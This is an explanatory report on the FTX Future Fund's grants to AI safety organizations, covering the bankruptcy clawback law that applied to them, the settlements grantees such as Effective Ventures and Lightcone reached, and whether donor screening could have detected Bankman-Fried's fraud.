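# Whether AI safety organizations should screen donors after the FTX collapse

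## What was the FTX money, and who in AI safety had taken it?

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange, where customers deposited money to trade digital currencies such as Bitcoin. Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded it in 2019, and it filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 after customers rushed to withdraw billions of dollars. Kahn (2022), in *Why Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research*, called him a major donor to AI safety, the field that works on preventing powerful AI from causing a catastrophe. He gave to the field mainly through the FTX Future Fund, which ended along with the exchange.

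After the collapse, some AI safety organizations and researchers were still waiting for money that the fund had promised and would now probably never pay. Others had already received grants and had to ask whether FTX's creditors could demand them back. On the EA Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites widely used in the field, users began to argue about whether organizations should check a donor's character and the source of the money before accepting it.

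### The exchange and the trading firm

Bankman-Fried controlled two businesses that he presented as separate. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange that held customers' deposits. It was once the world's second largest, according to *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026). Alameda Research was a trading firm that traded cryptocurrency for its own profit. Bankman-Fried told customers that FTX held their deposits in custody, separate from its own assets, and that Alameda had no privileged access to the exchange.

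Neither statement was true. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York described how the money moved in *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison*. Bankman-Fried directed colleagues to alter FTX's computer code so that Alameda could withdraw effectively unlimited amounts, and he channelled billions of dollars of deposits to the trading firm. The money went to investments, real estate, political contributions and repaying Alameda's own loans. He hid this with false statements to banks, inflated revenue figures for investors and backdated contracts. Prosecutors estimated that he stole over $8 billion from customers. FTX's investors lost more than $1.7 billion, and Alameda's lenders lost more than $1.3 billion.

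A jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit over $11 billion. On appeal, he argued that the trial judge should have let him show that his investments were sound and that everyone would eventually have got their money back. The appeals court rejected this in June 2026, holding that he defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, however strongly he believed he might return it (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court*, 2026). In September he asked the US Supreme Court to review the case (Law360, *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*).

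### How the Future Fund gave money away

Bankman-Fried belonged to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where a donation will do the most good. Some of them choose well-paid careers to donate more, which they call earning to give. He had presented his own career that way since he was about 20. In early 2022 his estimated net worth was $24 billion.

The Future Fund, a programme of the FTX Foundation, opened at the end of February 2022. It planned to distribute at least $100 million that year, and possibly $1 billion (FTX Future Fund, 2022, *Announcing the Future Fund*). Most of the money was to come from Bankman-Fried, with major contributions from three of his colleagues, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. The fund's causes included the safe development of AI, pandemics, economic growth and several others. Nick Beckstead, who ran the foundation, said in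 May 2022 that about five people worked there. "It's a bit shoestring," he told the Associated Press (Beaty and Gamboa, 2022, *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried's 'effective altruism' mindset for FTX troubles*).

The fund had five people to give away $100 million a year, so it made decisions quickly and let others make some of them. It held a three-week open call that drew more than 1,700 applications and funded 69 of them, for $27 million. Its staff also picked 25 projects, for about $73 million. And it recruited regrantors, independent people who worked part-time and each received a budget to award to others, largely at their own discretion. *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (Aschenbrenner and Beckstead, 2022) announced a first group of 21, with budgets typically between $250,000 and a few million dollars. By early April there were more than 100. The fund paid them according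 to the volume and quality of their grantmaking. It usually approved their choices within 72 hours, after checking mainly for possible harms, conflicts of interest and effects on the community.

Regranting mattered more to AI safety than to the fund as a whole. By mid-June 2022 the fund had made 76 grants and investments in AI, worth about $20 million, and 60 of them had come through regrantors. So the typical AI recipient had dealt with a part-time grantmaker. Nearly two-thirds of all regrants were for less than $50,000, and recipients of grants that small seldom have a lawyer or finance department to ask about the funder.

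Universities do have such departments, and some asked about the FTX Foundation. Under the launch post, a commenter from the University of California, Irvine, wrote that the university had been unable to confirm the foundation's status as a tax-exempt charity, as state tax law and its own policy required. Without proof, it would have to charge its full overhead rate instead of the 10 percent the fund allowed. Staff at Berkeley asked for the foundation's full name, its address and its charitable status in the Bahamas. These questions were about the foundation's legal status, not the source of its money.

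The Future Fund was a programme, and several different entities paid its grants. The money could come from FTX Foundation Inc., a nonprofit corporation, or from a foundation board member's donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity whose holder recommends where the money should go. Investments in companies could go through yet another entity. The bankruptcy filing covered 134 companies, apparently not including FTX Foundation Inc., so it mattered which entity had paid a grantee who later faced a demand for repayment.

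### What the published totals count

Several totals for FTX's giving are in circulation. They differ because they cover different givers, different causes and different stages of payment.

| Total | Whose money | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $132 million, June 2022 | Future Fund | 262 grants and investments, all causes |
| About $160 million, September 2022 | Future Fund | Commitments for all causes, including instalments not yet due |
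| $190 million, November 2022 | FTX Foundation and related nonprofits | Donations to all causes, by their own account |
| Over $530 million, December 2022 | Bankman-Fried and his colleagues | AI only: grants and investments, given or promised |

The $160 million is an updated figure for the $132 million, which appears in a news report carried by ABI, the American Bankruptcy Institute. The $190 million covers more because, as Beaty and Gamboa explained, it includes other nonprofits funded mostly by Bankman-Fried and other top FTX executives. The June total already included regrants, so adding about $30 million of regrants to the fund's $160 million to reach $190 million probably counts them twice.

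None of these figures is a total of cash received. About a month before the collapse, the FTX Foundation put its donations to date at $140 million, including $90 million through the Future Fund. The fund had committed $160 million, which suggests that much of that was still unpaid, and even the $90 million may have included instalments that had not gone out.

The largest figure for spending on AI dangers, more than $530 million, comes from the New York Times article *How the Collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's Crypto Empire Has Disrupted A.I* (2022). It is also the figure most likely to mislead, because most of the money was an investment rather than a gift. According to *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a newsletter item that summarized the article, the money had gone or was due to go to more than 70 AI-related organizations, with $500 million going to the AI company Anthropic. FTX's side received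 shares for that $500 million, and a bankrupt company can sell shares it holds without asking anyone for money back.

Excluding Anthropic, the total was about $30 million, which matches the amount the Future Fund had earmarked for AI safety, according to the same newsletter. This is the relevant figure for donor screening. It was a lot of money for the field at the time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large funder, spent about $7 million on AI safety in all of 2022, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*.

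### Who received it

The recipients had little in common besides the funder:

- **A fiscal sponsor.** Effective Ventures (EV) is a pair of charities, one British and one American, that legally housed other projects and received donations for them. One was the Centre for Effective Altruism, which Beaty and Gamboa listed among the fund's largest grantees.
- **A research group.** The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, was awarded $1.25 million.
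- **A field-building group.** The Center for AI Safety, which does research and also brings new people into the field, received $6.5 million, a sum that FTX's new managers later looked at recovering, according to Nover, in *Hard Numbers*.
- **A university.** Cornell received $1.5 million for AI safety research.
- **Individual researchers.** Across all the fund's causes, at least 20 people at top universities had grants of more than $100,000 each, according to ABI. At the small end, one freelance researcher had two grants that came to $33,000.

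Some of the money also reached people indirectly. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had no formal tie to FTX despite its name, was another large grantee, and it makes its own grants to people starting out in AI safety. A researcher could therefore be living on FTX money without having applied to FTX.

### The end of the fund

Grantees had almost no warning. In early November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported on the ties between FTX and Alameda, and customers began withdrawing their money. The Future Fund's team resigned on the night of Thursday 10 November. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote on the EA Forum that they could no longer process grants, that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind the fund, and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. FTX, Alameda and dozens of affiliated companies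 filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on Friday 11 November, and Bankman-Fried resigned from FTX. Some accounts date the team's resignation to the 11th, perhaps because it was already Friday in Europe when the post went up.

The fund had existed for less than nine months.

### What donor screening asks

Donor screening, or donor due diligence, means checking who a donor is, where the money comes from and what taking it would risk, before accepting a gift. Charities had rules for this long before FTX. The three checks are separate, so a donor can pass one and fail another.

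The courts have found that the billions that went from customers to Alameda were not lawfully the donor's, and the appeals court's reasoning leaves little room for a defense based on good intentions. Someone can sincerely want to fund AI safety and expect to repay everyone while giving away other people's money. But the verdict came in 2023, and an organization that looked into the money's source in the spring of 2022 would have found that the donor was a celebrated billionaire and that there was no court case.

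People can judge whether to associate with a donor without knowing of any crime. Oliver Habryka, the head of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, thought Bankman-Fried was dishonest well before the collapse, but Lightcone still took a Future Fund grant. In the comments beneath the resignation post by Beckstead and colleagues, Habryka explained that his policy was to accept money from people he thought immoral if they gave it openly and willingly. He thought taking Bankman-Fried's money would leave other funders with more to spend on better things and leave Lightcone freer to pursue its own aims. But he did not want a longer entanglement, so when Lightcone needed a loan arrangement to buy a property, he encouraged it to use a different funder.

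The last question is whether the organization can survive losing the money. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, had received a third of a $5 million grant from another Bankman-Fried foundation for reporting on pandemics when the rest was put on hold. It said it would carry on with other resources. A doctoral student at Cambridge had to leave the programme when their FTX funding fell through. An honest donor whose wealth is in one volatile company can also fail to deliver promised funding. FTX grantees faced the further risk that they could have to repay money they had already received and, in many cases, spent.

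## What could grantees be made to repay, and what did they repay?

Future Fund grantees could owe money to FTX's creditors without having done anything wrong. A bankrupt company usually can't pay everyone, so US law lets the bankruptcy estate demand the return of some of what the company paid out before it failed. This is meant to keep people who received money shortly before the bankruptcy from doing better than the rest. Grantees risked two kinds of clawback, preference claims and fraudulent transfer claims.

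### Preference claims

A preference claim lets the estate recover a payment that a company made to one creditor shortly before bankruptcy, leaving less for the others. The U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* (2016) requires the estate to show that the company was insolvent when it paid a debt it already owed, and that the creditor received more than it would have in a liquidation. The payment must fall within 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, or within a year if the creditor was an insider. The court presumes insolvency during those 90 days. FTX's 90-day window opened on 13 August 2022. The newer wording in the U.S. Code's *11 U.S.C. § 547 Preferences* also requires the estate to consider the recipient's likely defenses.

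The preference rule fits grants badly, because a gift does not normally pay a debt. An instalment under a binding grant agreement might, and a grantee with such an agreement could also file its own claim for unpaid instalments. In November 2022, lawyers disagreed about whether preference claims against grantees would succeed. But a demand letter costs almost nothing to send, so anyone paid since mid-August could expect one, however weak the claim.

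### Fraudulent transfer claims

The larger threat to grantees came from FTX's bankruptcy estate. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy*, the estate can undo transfers that the company made up to two years before filing. For FTX, that period began on 11 November 2020 and included every grant the Future Fund paid.

A fraudulent transfer claim does not require the recipient to have taken part in any fraud. The estate can win by proving that the company made the transfer with actual intent to "hinder, delay, or defraud" someone it owed or would come to owe. Bankman-Fried's conviction would help prove that intent, but the estate would still have to connect his intent to the particular transfer.

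The estate can also win without proving bad intent. It then has to show that the company received less than "reasonably equivalent value" and that the company was insolvent at the time, became insolvent because of the transfer, had too little capital for its business, or expected debts it could not pay. This looks like the easier route for a grant. FTX got nothing back that it could sell or use to pay creditors, so the argument would mostly be about its finances on the day of the grant.

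The estate can also use state law, because the U.S. Code lets it bring fraudulent transfer claims that an ordinary unsecured creditor could have brought. Most states have a statute similar to the federal one, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *The Trustees Power to Avoid Fraudulent Transfers*, and the state lookback period can be longer, according to *Enhancing the Estate*. This made no difference to Future Fund grantees, whose grants all fell within the two-year federal period, but it could matter to someone who took money from Bankman-Fried's companies in 2019 or 2020.

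### Good faith is only half a defense

Under the U.S. Code, a recipient who acted in good faith can keep the money only to the extent that it "gave value to the debtor", and value means property, or paying off or securing a debt. A firm that sold FTX computers at the market price had given value, but a research group that spent its grant on studying AI had not, even if the research did a lot of good. This is less protection than some legal commentators suggested in November 2022, when they told the press, mostly with political donations in mind, that innocent recipients would probably be safe.

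Grantees could try to argue that FTX got a better reputation in return for its grants, but a reputation probably doesn't count as property, and creditors can't divide it among themselves.

The estate can pursue the first recipient of the money and anyone that recipient passed it to, according to the text on FindLaw. But a later recipient is safe if it gave something of value for the money, acted in good faith and didn't know that the estate could undo the original transfer. A researcher paid a month's salary for a month's work should be safe, as should a landlord paid rent. An organization that received a gift from the first recipient is in a weaker position because it gave nothing in exchange.

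This is why grantees gained little from FTX Foundation Inc. apparently staying out of the bankruptcy. If the foundation's money came from a bankrupt FTX company, the foundation was the first recipient and the grantee was the second. The route the money took could occasionally help a grantee. If FTX paid an employee an ordinary salary and the employee gave some of it away through a donor-advised fund, the estate might be unable to reverse the salary payment, and then it would have no claim against the fund or the grantee.

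### The protection for charitable gifts

In the US, the *Religious Liberty and Charitable Donation Protection Act of 1998* protects some donations to charity from clawback. It covers gifts of cash or financial instruments worth up to 15 percent of the donor's gross annual income, or more if that was consistent with the donor's past giving. The estate can't recover such a gift on the ground that the donor was insolvent, under either federal bankruptcy law or state law.

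None of this helped FTX grantees, because the donor must be a "natural person" (a human being) and FTX was a company. The Act also still allows claims based on actual intent to defraud, so a gift from a human fraudster would still be at risk if the estate could prove that intent.

Habryka, whose organization the estate sued, argued on the EA Forum that extending the Act to companies and foundations would be a substantial improvement. Another commenter thought it would have done little for Lightcone, because the estate could still allege intent to defraud. The commenter also doubted that Congress could find a sensible limit for companies, because some, such as grocery chains, have enormous revenue and very little profit. Their last objection was that most people would rather see their money go to charity than to their creditors, so protecting last-minute gifts would tempt owners of failing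 businesses to give everything away. That objection seems strong here, since the Future Fund made all its grants in the nine months before the bankruptcy.

### A worked example

Suppose an FTX company paid an AI safety group $1 million in June 2022. By 11 November the group had spent $700,000 on salaries and rent and had $300,000 left.

1. June is more than 90 days before the filing, so the estate has no preference claim.
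2. June is well within two years, so a fraudulent transfer claim is possible.
3. FTX received nothing in return. The estate now has to prove either that FTX was insolvent in June or that it made the grant with intent to defraud.
4. The group took the money in good faith, but it gave no value to FTX, so it has no right to keep any part of the grant.
5. FTX was not a natural person, so the 1998 Act does not apply.

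If the estate proves its case, the court can order the group to repay the value of what it received. The sum is:

*amount received − value given to FTX = $1,000,000 − $0 = $1,000,000*

The group still owes the whole million, even though it has spent $700,000 on staff and rent. The staff and the landlord keep that money because they gave work and office space in exchange. The group has to find $700,000 elsewhere, which for a charity usually means from other donors.

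If the group had granted $100,000 of the money to a student, the estate could have pursued the student too. But the estate can recover the money only once, so the total would still be $1 million.

In practice the estate may accept less than the full amount, because it has to prove insolvency or intent and pay its lawyers, and a group that has $300,000 can't pay a $1 million judgment in full.

### The deadline for suing

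The two-year look-back is separate from the deadline for suing, which is also two years. The look-back puts payments made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing at risk. Under the U.S. Code, the deadline for suing normally falls two years after the case formally begins. In a voluntary bankruptcy like FTX's, the case begins on the filing date, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. So the estate could challenge a grant from March 2022, but it had to sue by November 2024.

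The estate does not appear to have obtained an extension. After that date, a grantee was generally safe under US law unless the estate had already sued or the grantee had signed an agreement to extend the deadline. A demand letter does not extend it. Other countries may allow longer. A grantee in New Zealand thought the period there was six years, though he doubted that FTX's lawyers would hire local counsel to recover a small grant.

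### What grantees repaid

Most of the recoveries happened without a lawsuit. In 2024 the bankruptcy court appointed an independent examiner to review the investigations into FTX, and Molly, a lawyer at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, highlighted the report's passage on charities. FTX's companies had made over 1,200 charitable donations. The estate's lawyers pursued them from largest to smallest and concluded that the smallest would cost more to pursue than they would bring in. By then they had collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without litigation. The cutoff was unclear, and Molly knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received clawback letters.

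| Recipient | FTX money at issue | What it repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures (EV) | $26.8 million, received in 2022 | $26.8 million |
| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | $1.25 million | The full grant, less expenses |
| GiveWell | $1.5 million, received through another charity | $625,000 |
| CFAR and Lightcone | About $4 million in grants | $1.7 million |
| Center for AI Safety | $6.5 million | Unclear |

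EV's settlement came to $26,786,503, everything its two charities had received from FTX in 2022. The US charity's share was $22.5 million, as Habryka noted when it asked the court for approval. Most of that share was meant for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview, which advises donors, and about $750,000 was for the Long-Term Future Fund. EV said it had already secured the funding for the settlements and would not use new donations. It also sought clearance under UK money-laundering rules, because handling money that one suspects is the proceeds of crime can be an offense in the UK.

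GiveWell's case closely resembles the worked example. GiveWell, which recommends charities mainly in global health, says it received $1.5 million of FTX money through another nonprofit, the New Venture Fund, and directed all of it to its recommended charities in May 2022. The estate proposed that GiveWell and the New Venture Fund each repay half, less legal and administrative costs. GiveWell paid its share from unrestricted funds in May 2024. In return, the estate would not pursue the charities that had received the money.

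The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that supports university researchers, also returned FTX money under a settlement. The outcome for the Center for AI Safety is less clear. FTX's new managers inquired into the $6.5 million it had received, but the inquiry was not a lawsuit. Any claim would have lapsed unless the estate had filed it, settled it or extended the deadline by November 2024.

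### The suit against CFAR and Lightcone

Lightcone was part of its fiscal sponsor, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit known for workshops on reasoning. The estate sued both on 13 May 2024, according to the docket in PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). It also sued the company that owned Lightcone's Berkeley property, the Rose Garden Inn. The Longterm Wiki puts the disputed transfers at $4.9 million and reports the estate's complaint that CFAR had repeatedly ignored its attempts to make contact.

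According to Habryka, however, Lightcone had received about $4 million in grants and had spent almost all of it by the time FTX collapsed, on its offices, LessWrong and a related research forum. The other $1 million was a deposit that FTX had covered for the purchase of the inn. He wrote that Lightcone had never owned that money and that the company that handled the sale still held it. The sale had closed on 4 November 2022, a week before the bankruptcy, and afterwards nobody he knew at FTX was left to collect the deposit.

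He had offered the estate what he called a large fraction of Lightcone's assets and cash, roughly $700,000 to $900,000. The estate rejected it without a counteroffer. A commenter calculated that this was about 17.5 cents on the dollar and questioned whether Lightcone's ability to pay justified accepting so little, when the estate also had claims against CFAR and the property company.

Habryka admitted that he had not answered some of the estate's letters. He had spent months interviewing bankruptcy lawyers and, as he remembered it, every one of them told him to wait. He later thought this advice was a mistake.

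Lightcone settled the case later in 2024 for $1.7 million, about twice its original offer and somewhat under half of what FTX had given it. Legal fees came to roughly another 15 percent of the grants, so Lightcone spent well over half their value on the settlement and fees combined. The case also took most of Habryka's energy for a year.

Lightcone did not have $1.7 million, so Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the fund's parent organization provided the money, partly as an advance on future grants. Lightcone receives only half of what the fund's advisers recommend for it until $1.29 million has been recovered. The arrangement was still reducing its income in late 2025, three years after FTX failed.

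### Should grantees have returned the money voluntarily?

Grantees began arguing about repayment within days of the collapse, long before anyone knew what the estate would demand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, defended keeping pay for work already done. A researcher who took a grant in good faith, did the research and spent the money on rent is in much the same position as an employee of a company that turned out to be a fraud, and few people would expect that company's cleaners to return their wages.

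The law supports this view only in part. A researcher employed by a nonprofit that FTX funded probably can't be made to repay their salary, but one who did the same work on a direct grant from FTX might have to repay the grant. There seems to be little moral difference between them. The comparison with wages is less convincing for an organization with reserves, which can repay without leaving anyone unable to pay rent.

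The case for helping the estate starts with FTX's customers, who had paid for the research without agreeing to it. A commenter who debated the law with Habryka argued that a charity gets at least some value for its mission from a donation, while the victims get nothing. Another asked why Lightcone had not offered the money back unprompted, given how much Habryka had written about the harm FTX did. Habryka replied that the money was gone or committed by the time the fraud became clear. Lightcone had asked Open Philanthropy for money to repay creditors, but Open Philanthropy declined. Habryka said he would probably have returned the funds if Lightcone had been able to.

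In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC wrote that it believed its $1.25 million grant "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It set the full amount aside until it was clear how to return it responsibly. ARC called its own decision easy because it had not spent most of the grant and had other supporters willing to fill the gap. It thought the question was harder for groups that had spent the money on projects they would not otherwise have started.

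The worked example shows that spending the money makes no difference to the legal claim, but ARC was right that it matters morally. An organization that returns unspent money gives up future work, while one that has already spent it must ask other donors, who took nothing from anyone, to repay FTX's creditors. Awkwardly, this means an organization that spent quickly morally owes less than a careful one that saved.

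Waiting, as ARC did, also avoided the risk of paying twice, because a grantee who sent money directly to FTX customers might still have owed the full amount to the estate.

The estate's finances then improved far more than expected in 2022. By May 2024 it expected to have up to $16.3 billion to pay about $11 billion in debts, and Fortune (2024) reported that most customers would get 118 percent of what they had held. Part of the money came from FTX's shares in the AI company Anthropic. *FTX Customers Poised to Recover All Funds Lost in Collapse* (2024) reports that the estate had by then sold about two-thirds of those shares for $884 million. The estate paid the first $1.2 billion in February 2025 to customers with claims under $50,000, according to Fortune (2025).

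The later rise in the value of shares FTX held did not eliminate the claims against grantees. A claim based on insolvency depends on FTX's finances when it made the grant, and later gains do not show that it could have paid its debts then. A claim based on actual intent to hinder, delay or defraud creditors does not require insolvency.

The repayment of customers weakens the moral case for returning grants voluntarily. In 2022, returned money seemed likely to go toward deposits that customers would otherwise lose. ARC had said it might reconsider returning its grant if customers were unexpectedly repaid in full, but it returned the grant in 2024 anyway. One individual grantee waited until the deadline for suing had passed and then gave the whole grant to global poverty charities.

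"Repaid in full" also overstates what customers received, because the percentages are based on the dollar value of their holdings when FTX failed. Customers who had held bitcoin missed most of its later rise. Some customers had already sold their claims to hedge funds and other investors, at first for a few cents on the dollar. By May 2024, buyers were offering 101 percent, according to Fortune. Money that grantees returned to the estate could not reach the customers who had sold.

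## What does donor screening check, and would it have caught FTX?

Effective Ventures (EV) had rules for checking donors before the FTX Future Fund existed. It introduced them after US authorities charged another of its donors, who had also made his fortune from a cryptocurrency exchange. EV later returned all the money it had received from FTX in 2022.

### The Delo case and the 2021 rules

Ben Delo co-founded BitMEX, a cryptocurrency derivatives exchange, and was a major donor to effective altruism. On 1 October 2020, the press reported that US authorities had charged BitMEX and several people involved with it, including Delo. EV, then called the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), learned of the charges from those reports, according to CEA's *Operations update on donations*.

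Prosecutors accused BitMEX's founders of deliberately failing to set up know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which confirm who a customer is. One of them, Delo, pleaded guilty in February 2022 to one count of violating the Bank Secrecy Act, a US anti-money-laundering law. That June a judge sentenced him to 30 months' probation, and he paid a $10 million penalty, according to The Wall Street Journal's *BitMEX Co-Founder Sentenced to Probation on U.S. Compliance Charge* (2022). His lawyer called it a compliance failure and said BitMEX was not designed to get around US law. President Trump pardoned Delo and his two co-founders in March 2025, according to Reuters' *Trump pardons BitMEX co-founders, White House official says*.

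In February 2021, while the case was still open, the Centre for Effective Altruism announced new rules for itself and the projects it housed. An outside firm would do know-your-customer (KYC) research on everyone who gave more than $20,000 a year. TRM, a company that traces cryptocurrency, would check where crypto donations came from. Lawyers were also helping it write a policy covering all donors.

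A search for criminal cases could not have found the charges against Delo before prosecutors filed them. It would have been more useful for his later gifts, because anyone who screened him in 2021 would have seen the charges. They would then have had to make their own ethical judgment about whether the charges were a reason to refuse his money.

### EV's rules after FTX

EV still had a screening policy when the FTX money arrived, but it is unclear how well staff followed it. Zachary Robinson, who became interim chief executive of EV's US charity in January 2023, later wrote that he did not know how much effort had gone into researching donors. *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF*, a July 2024 EA Forum post reviewing the public record, still listed as an open question whether EV had applied the 2021 rules to FTX.

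Under the new rules, which Robinson described in 2024, staff check the background of everyone who gives, or seems likely to give, more than $50,000 to EV or one of its projects. They use World-Check, a commercial database that relies mainly on legal investigations and reports of misconduct. EV can also reject a donor over their character without evidence of a crime, and it has become more willing to do so since FTX. It keeps an internal list of people whose money it won't take. At least one project had decided not to approach a donor because of the new process, but EV had not yet returned a donation over such concerns.

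Not every fundraiser knows who is on the list, so a project could spend months seeking a donation that EV would refuse. The $50,000 threshold also suits a large charity. It was less than 0.1 percent of what EV's two charities received in 2023, whereas a small AI safety group might run on that sum for months. Robinson advised other organizations not to copy the figure without considering their own needs.

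He approved of the changes but thought that even the new process would probably have missed the fraud at FTX. Finding it would have taken at least an audit by financial experts.

### What each check could have found

EV already knew Bankman-Fried by the spring of 2022. He had worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism for about two months in 2017 and sat on its US board until 2019. According to *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF*, he had also given at least a tenth of what 80,000 Hours raised in its first six years. If EV had run all these checks on him that spring, searches would have turned up no court case and plenty of praise, since he was posing for magazine covers almost until the collapse, as Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022) pointed out.

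Tracing would have helped even less. It works only on gifts of cryptocurrency, and EV's UK charity held its FTX money in pounds and dollars, according to *Charity Inquiry* (2024), a report by the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. If FTX had sent cryptocurrency, TRM could have followed the coins back from one digital wallet to another and might have noticed coins from a known theft. But the trail would probably have ended at an FTX wallet. Exchanges pool their customers' coins, so the trace would not have shown whether FTX still had enough to repay its customers.

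Asking about Bankman-Fried's character was more promising, because about half of Alameda's staff had left in early 2018 and many of them distrusted him. But this only works if someone asks and the people who know are willing to talk. One early employee told TIME, for its article *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, that Bankman-Fried's standing in effective altruism discouraged people from speaking out, especially if they wanted to work in the movement. An AI safety researcher with friends at Alameda later admitted he had not pressed them for details, partly because he thought one of them had signed an agreement not to criticize the company.

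He may have been wrong about that. A former employee who also left in 2018 wrote in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* that their own severance agreement had no such clause, and that Bankman-Fried didn't mind them telling job candidates not to join. A screener who called this person would have heard that Bankman-Fried was a bad manager but had been fair about money when they left.

An audit could have shown whether FTX still had its customers' deposits, but only if the auditors checked the right things. FTX had audited accounts, but commenters under the former employee's post explained that the auditors had not examined its internal controls, meaning the rules about who could move money and who checked them. US law did not require a private company to have those audited. A charity that asked only whether FTX had audited accounts would have been told yes, without learning whether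 the deposits were still there. One commenter on the EA Forum thought a competent forensic accountant would have needed only a few days inside FTX to see the problem, but a grantee can't send an accountant into a donor's company without permission.

### Professional investors missed it too

After the collapse, many people defended the grantees by pointing out that professional investors had also trusted FTX. It had raised about $2 billion, including roughly $200 million from the venture capital firm Sequoia and about $100 million each from SoftBank and a Canadian teachers' pension plan. Kaufman (2022), in *If Professional Investors Missed This*, accepted part of this defense. He did not think FTX's young founders, its Bahamas address or its huge profits were strong evidence of fraud. But he thought effective altruists had far more at stake than the investors. An investment fund spreads its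 money over many companies and can lose only what it puts in. Effective altruism relied on FTX for a much larger share of its funding, and it had also lent Bankman-Fried its reputation.

There is another reason not to treat an investment as proof of honesty. Suppose a fund believes there is a 25 percent chance that a company is a fraud and will become worthless, and a 75 percent chance that its shares will triple in value. The average value of a $1 million investment is then:

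*0.75 × $3 million + 0.25 × $0 = $2.25 million*

The fund can sensibly invest even if it suspects fraud. A charity that accepts a $1 million grant at the same odds has a one in four chance of facing a demand for repayment, legal bills and public association with a criminal. The grant may still be worth taking, but the charity can't assume that the fund's investigation covered what the charity needs to know.

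In the replies to Kaufman, Ben Kuhn argued that effective altruists also had better opportunities to investigate than investors, who often have to decide quickly. People in the movement had known Bankman-Fried for years and could have asked about the departures from Alameda. Other commenters gave examples of people with stronger reasons than the venture capitalists to check on FTX. Benjamin Todd pointed to the professional traders who used the exchange, some of whom could have gone out of business if it failed. Another commenter mentioned FTX's own employees, many of whom kept much of their savings there. FTX's legal and compliance staff apparently did not know about the fraud either.

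These people had strong reasons to look for fraud, and some worked in the same building as the people committing it. Since they missed it, it is hard to believe that a charity would have found the missing deposits just by caring more. Kaufman's argument is still a good reason to prepare for a donor's failure. As one reply put it, people wear seatbelts because a crash is possible, even when they don't expect one on a particular trip.

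### The warnings from 2018

Some people in effective altruism had information that most investors lacked. In April 2018, four Alameda executives offered Bankman-Fried a buyout if he would resign as chief executive. In a document prepared for the meeting and seen by TIME, they accused him of "misreporting numbers" and of failing to tell investors about poor results. He refused the offer, and they left. One of the four, Tara Mac Aulay, had co-founded Alameda and previously run the Centre for Effective Altruism. In 2022 she said publicly that she had left partly because of concerns about "risk management and business ethics," according to Semafor. The 2018 document does not prove that every accusation in it was true.

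It is less certain what the movement's leaders heard. Four people told TIME that Mac Aulay and others had warned three of them in 2018:

- Will MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism and later advised the Future Fund
- Nick Beckstead, who later ran the Future Fund
- Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of Open Philanthropy

According to these people, the warnings covered dishonesty, sexual relationships with subordinates, and a broken promise about who would own the company. TIME also saw emails in which someone wrote that they had raised concerns about Bankman-Fried's trustworthiness with MacAskill and that he had dismissed them as "rumor." MacAskill has since said that the complaints he heard were about poor management and too much risk, and that he learned of the dispute only afterwards. Semafor reported that the Centre's trustees considered the allegations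 in 2018 and took no action, but that account came from one unnamed person.

In July 2022, while the Future Fund was making grants, someone also warned a private chat group for senior effective altruists that a government employee had mentioned investigating Bankman-Fried for a crime. The New Yorker published the messages, and *Insider EA content in Gideon Lewis-Kraus's recent New Yorker*, a discussion on the EA Forum, quotes them at length. The messages do not establish that there was an investigation, and the person who sent them was mostly worried about the movement's reputation. MacAskill said he did not recall seeing them. One commenter on the EA Forum thought the muted response was unremarkable, because every prominent person attracts vague accusations.

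According to TIME, none of the people who complained in 2018 and 2019 say they warned of specific crimes or foresaw the fraud. The closest thing to a clue was Alameda's bookkeeping. Naia Bouscal, a former engineer there, recalled that the firm did not know how much money it had, and that Bankman-Fried kept its operating money and trading money in one pool. A commenter on *Personal reflections on FTX* (MacAskill, 2024) called this kind of mixing a recognized sign of fraud. But the money in that pool was Alameda's, and FTX did not exist yet, so there were no customer deposits to take.

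These warnings were enough to show that Bankman-Fried was a risky donor. Half his staff had walked out, former colleagues accused him of misleading investors, and his fortune depended on a private company in a poorly regulated industry. But these facts would not have revealed that FTX's deposits were missing. The researcher who had failed to press his friends for details knew that some of them thought Bankman-Fried was untrustworthy. Yet when a cryptocurrency trader asked him, days before the bankruptcy, whether Bankman-Fried had stolen customers' money, he replied that he would be pretty surprised.

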